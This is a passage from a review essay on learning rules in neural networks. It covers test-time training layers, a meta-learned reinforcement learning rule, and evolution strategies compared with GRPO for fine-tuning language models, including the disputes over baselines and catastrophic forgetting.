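The delta rule can also be read as gradient descent inside the model. If S should map the key k to the value v, its error is ½‖Sk − v‖². The gradient of this error with respect to S is (Sk − v)kᵀ, and a downhill step of size β gives the delta rule. The memory can therefore be any small network that takes gradient steps as the text arrives, not just a single matrix.

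Sun and colleagues built such layers in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024), with either a matrix or a two-layer network as the memory. In models with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights, these layers matched or beat both a transformer and Mamba, a recurrent model. *Titans* (2025), from Google, used a deeper memory network that made larger updates for more surprising text.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) goes further by updating part of the model's main network while it reads, continuing to train it to predict the next word. An outer loop of gradient training chooses starting weights from which this learning works well. With 3 billion weights, the model gained as much from longer contexts as a transformer with full attention did, and ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens.

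Like an evolved plastic network, these models have an outer loop and an inner loop, but gradient descent runs the outer loop and people chose the inner loop's learning rule. That rule, the delta rule, dates from 1960, and its use in language models does not come from the small evolutionary experiments that arrived at it independently. The weights learned in the inner loop also normally return to their starting values before the next text, so they don't provide the lasting learning that Dupoux and colleagues find missing.

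### A learning rule that nobody wrote by hand

The closest large-scale case of a discovered learning rule comes from reinforcement learning. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the hand-designed rule with a neural network. This network takes an agent's predictions, actions and rewards over a period of time and produces targets. The agent then updates its weights by gradient descent to bring its outputs closer to those targets. Some of the agent's predictions had no predefined meaning, so the search could also discover what was useful to predict.

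Populations of agents learned in many environments at once, while an outer loop adjusted their learning rule to increase their reward. A rule discovered on 57 Atari games beat all existing methods on those games, including MuZero, and did well on benchmarks not used to discover it. Another version, discovered on 103 environments, did even better on unfamiliar ones. This fits Chalmers's early finding that more varied tasks produce more general learning rules.

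However, the outer loop used gradients rather than mutation. The discovered rule also differs from the forms of synaptic plasticity in earlier sections because it sets targets for a whole agent, and ordinary gradient descent then changes the individual weights.

### Thirty copies of a billion-weight model

Researchers have also used evolutionary search to fine-tune large language models that gradient descent has already trained. Such and colleagues' genetic algorithm had evolved networks with at most about four million weights, and evolving billions seemed hopeless. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied an evolution strategy to every weight of models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using only 30 perturbed copies per iteration, whereas earlier work on much smaller networks had used 10,000 or more.

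The method resembles that of Salimans and colleagues. Each copy answers the training questions, always choosing its most probable next word, so differences in score come only from differences in weights. The program rescales the scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before it updates the central model. To save memory, it stores only the random seed for each copy, from which it can regenerate the noise.

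The main test was Countdown, in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues compared ES with two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO, which is widely used, generates several answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. They gave every method the same number of evaluations. They used the same settings for ES throughout, but tuned the reinforcement-learning methods for each model.

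| Model | Before tuning | PPO | GRPO (better of two settings) | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The smallest model's results suggest that ES might have an advantage when a model rarely succeeds. Reinforcement learning needs some good answers to reinforce, but this model solved only one problem in a thousand. ES changes the weights directly, so some of the altered copies may solve problems that the original almost never does.

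A possible reason 30 copies are enough is that the score depends strongly on only a few of the billions of directions in which the weights can move. Noise in the other directions would then do little harm to performance on the task being tuned.

In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), Sarkar and colleagues reduced the computation needed for large populations. They generated the noise for each weight matrix by multiplying two thin matrices, so a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs as few as 8,192 random numbers per copy instead of 16.8 million. Each copy's noise is very restricted, but the average over many copies is not. With a 1.5-billion-weight recurrent language model, their method reached 35% on Countdown, while GRPO reached 23% on the same hardware in the same time. They also trained a small language model from scratch with populations of up to 262,144.

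### Was reinforcement learning a weak opponent?

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used Qiu and colleagues' ES program but a different implementation of GRPO. On two models and four mathematical tasks, GRPO did better in seven of the eight combinations. Both teams tested these two models on Countdown:

| Model | Study | ES | GRPO |
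|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama, 1 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama, 1 billion | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The two groups report similar scores for ES on Llama, but GRPO scored far higher in Abdi and colleagues' experiments on both models. Much of the advantage Qiu and colleagues reported for ES may therefore reflect weaker GRPO runs in their experiments. Abdi and colleagues mention implementation, settings and evaluation as possible causes of the difference. They reported each run's best validation score, which could make both methods look better.

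Abdi and colleagues conclude that ES comes within three or four points of GRPO, which is true of seven of their eight comparisons, but with Llama on Countdown ES is 22 points behind. Cognizant's *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2026), a summary from the laboratory where most of Qiu's team works, also calls ES "competitive" with reinforcement learning on mathematical benchmarks and reports improvements on Sudoku and ARC-AGI's visual puzzles. ES is therefore a workable way to tune language models, but the evidence that it generally beats reinforcement learning is weak.

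### Does ES make a language model forget?

Qiu and colleagues had suggested that ES preserves a model's existing abilities. They tuned a 7-billion-weight model to give shorter answers and measured KL divergence, which is how much the tuned model's word probabilities differ from the original's. One ES setting and one GRPO setting earned similar rewards, 0.919 and 0.911, but the divergence was 0.81 for ES and 1.59 for GRPO. With little or no penalty for divergence, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, because the reward depended only on length. ES did not produce them, even without a penalty.

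But divergence was measured only on prompts like those used in training, and a model can change little on those and still lose an unrelated skill. To test for this, Abdi and colleagues tuned the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on Countdown and repeatedly checked it on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. The model tuned with ES had almost stopped improving on Countdown after about 200 iterations, but its HellaSwag score kept falling, eventually to about 10% below its best. The HellaSwag score of the model tuned with GRPO stayed stable.

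An earlier version of *Evolutionary Strategies at Scale lead to Catastrophic Forgetting* attributed the forgetting to the size and spread of the weight changes, and the version that the ACL conference published in July 2026 reaches the same conclusion. After 500 iterations, ES had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO, and GRPO had left about 95% of weights practically unchanged. The comparison used one model, one new task and one old task, with 30 copies per iteration. The association between distance and forgetting doesn't show that distance caused it.

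*Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues, 2026) is a reply from Qiu's group, with Qiu as a co-author. The team tuned models on Countdown, grade-school mathematics or logical proofs, and tested them on several other tasks. GRPO also caused forgetting in some cases, particularly after training on proofs, when models lost much of their skill at mathematics. Across models of different families and sizes, the median change on old tasks was −2.5 points for ES and +0.3 for GRPO. These results confirm that ES with 30 copies tends to cause more forgetting than GRPO.

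Schweighofer and colleagues prefer to call the loss "drift" because old skills often returned during training. In one run, the HellaSwag score fell by 8 points in the first 300 iterations and had fully recovered by the end. But over three runs, the average final score was 8.2 points below the original and results varied widely, so skills could not be relied on to return before training stopped.

### Why random drift matters

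Suppose a certain weight has no effect on Countdown. The copies' scores say nothing about which way to move it, but with only 30 copies, chance alone will make the better ones lean slightly one way. The central weight moves that way, and next time it may move another. If N is the number of copies and α is the step size (which here includes the factor 1/σ from the standard update), the typical distance from the start after T iterations is

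α√(T/N)

With α = 0.0005 (a value Qiu and colleagues used), 500 iterations and 30 copies, this drift comes to about 0.002 per weight. That is tiny, but the total distance over three billion weights is about 110, and some of those weights matter for other skills. Larger populations reduce the drift because chance differences average out. ES should move the weights about half as far with 128 copies as with 30, which is almost exactly what Schweighofer and colleagues measured.

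Their other remedy, anchored weight decay, pulls every weight back towards its original value θ₀ after each step. In one version, the pull is

θ ← θ − αλ(θ − θ₀)

With λ = 10 and α = 0.0005, each iteration removes 0.5% of the distance. Random drift then levels off at about the distance it would otherwise reach in 100 iterations. *Lifelong Evolution of Swarms* penalized genetic change for a similar purpose.

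Both remedies worked when Schweighofer and colleagues tuned a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on Countdown:

| Method | Change on Countdown, in points | Average change on six old tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ES, 30 copies | +45.3 | −5.2 |
| ES, 128 copies | +48.6 | −0.6 |
| ES, 256 copies | +48.4 | +0.3 |
| ES, 30 copies, anchored as above | +43.8 | −1.0 |

The anchor lowered performance on the new task by 1.5 points and increased running time by only 1 or 2%, while using 256 copies instead of 30 requires more than eight times as many evaluations.

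The results also contradict the idea that forgetting depends only on how far the weights move. With 256 copies, the weights still moved more than ten times as far as with GRPO, but the model's behaviour on old tasks changed by a similar amount. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* likewise reports that large weight changes do not necessarily cause catastrophic forgetting. On Countdown itself, GRPO changed the model's word probabilities much more than ES did, although it forgot less. Low divergence on the training task, which Qiu and colleagues offered as evidence, is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has kept its other skills.

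Nisioti and colleagues call the evidence from language models inconclusive, although ES had the best balance between learning and forgetting in many of their own control tasks. Scale may help to explain the difference. In their smallest tasks, ES tested 256 random directions, each forwards and backwards, for networks of about 400 weights. A language model tuned with 30 copies has 30 random directions for billions of weights, so much more of each step is noise. Also, the control networks had learned their old skills by ES, which tends to find solutions that tolerate noise, while the language models had learned theirs by gradient descent.

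No one has yet trained a language model on a long series of changing tasks with a large population or an anchor and compared it with well-tuned GRPO. If each new task requires the weights to move further from the original model, permanently anchoring them to that model could erase newly learned skills along with the drift. Moving the anchor after each task would protect those skills but let the drift build up again.

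### What nobody has evolved

No published study appears to have evolved plasticity rules for a network with billions of weights, whether or not its tasks changed. The main difficulty is that testing a rule requires running the network with it for a lifetime of learning. The number of coefficients need not be an obstacle, because a single rule with five coefficients can be used in a network of any size.

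If 30 copies of a fixed-weight model each answer 200 questions per iteration, they produce 3 million answers over 500 iterations. To evolve a rule that copes with change, each copy might need to face ten tasks in succession, with 1,000 questions on each, which would raise the total to 150 million. These answers also take longer to produce, because a plastic copy has to finish learning from one answer before it starts the next, while a fixed-weight copy can answer all its questions at once.

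Plastic copies also need more memory. Qiu and colleagues could recreate a copy from its random seed, but the seed can't restore what a plastic copy has learned since it was created. At two bytes per weight, each fully plastic copy of a 3-billion-weight model would need its own 6 gigabytes. Restricting plasticity to small matrices, as delta-rule layers do, would avoid most of this extra memory use.

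Shorter lives would take less compute, but Yaman and colleagues found that some of their evolved rules stopped improving around the age when evolution had stopped testing them. Evolution might also have an advantage over gradient descent when lives are long. Gradient training has to trace the effect of each coefficient through every later weight change, while ES needs only the final score. But it is hard to tell from that score which of many thousands of changes helped, so a search may need many more than 30 copies to get useful information from it.

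The rule also has to remain stable for the whole of a long life. Lin and Chen warn that a plain reward-modulated Hebbian rule can be unstable without extra constraints. Suppose the input is always 1, the output equals the weight and the reward is 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight grows by 1% per step, which multiplies it by about 21,000 in 1,000 steps. Oja's rule, one of the alternatives that Lin and Chen use, prevents this by subtracting a term that grows with the output:

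Δw = ηry(x − yw)

In the same example, the weight settles at 1.

Delta-rule layers are stable because their designers limited the keys and the learning rate. Each update multiplies the error for the current key by 1 − β‖k‖². The error can't grow if the key has length 1 and β is between 0 and 1, but it triples and changes sign with each update if the key has length 2 and β is 1. Evolution could easily produce an unstable rule like this unless the genome excludes it, and the rule could ruin the model after thousands of apparently successful steps.

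RWKV-7, the recurrent model that Sarkar and colleagues tuned, contains a form of the delta rule whose learning rates depend on the model's weights. By changing those weights, an evolutionary search could therefore adjust how such a model learns as well as the knowledge it starts with. But Sarkar and colleagues tuned it to solve fixed reasoning tasks, not to adapt to tasks that change while it processes its input.
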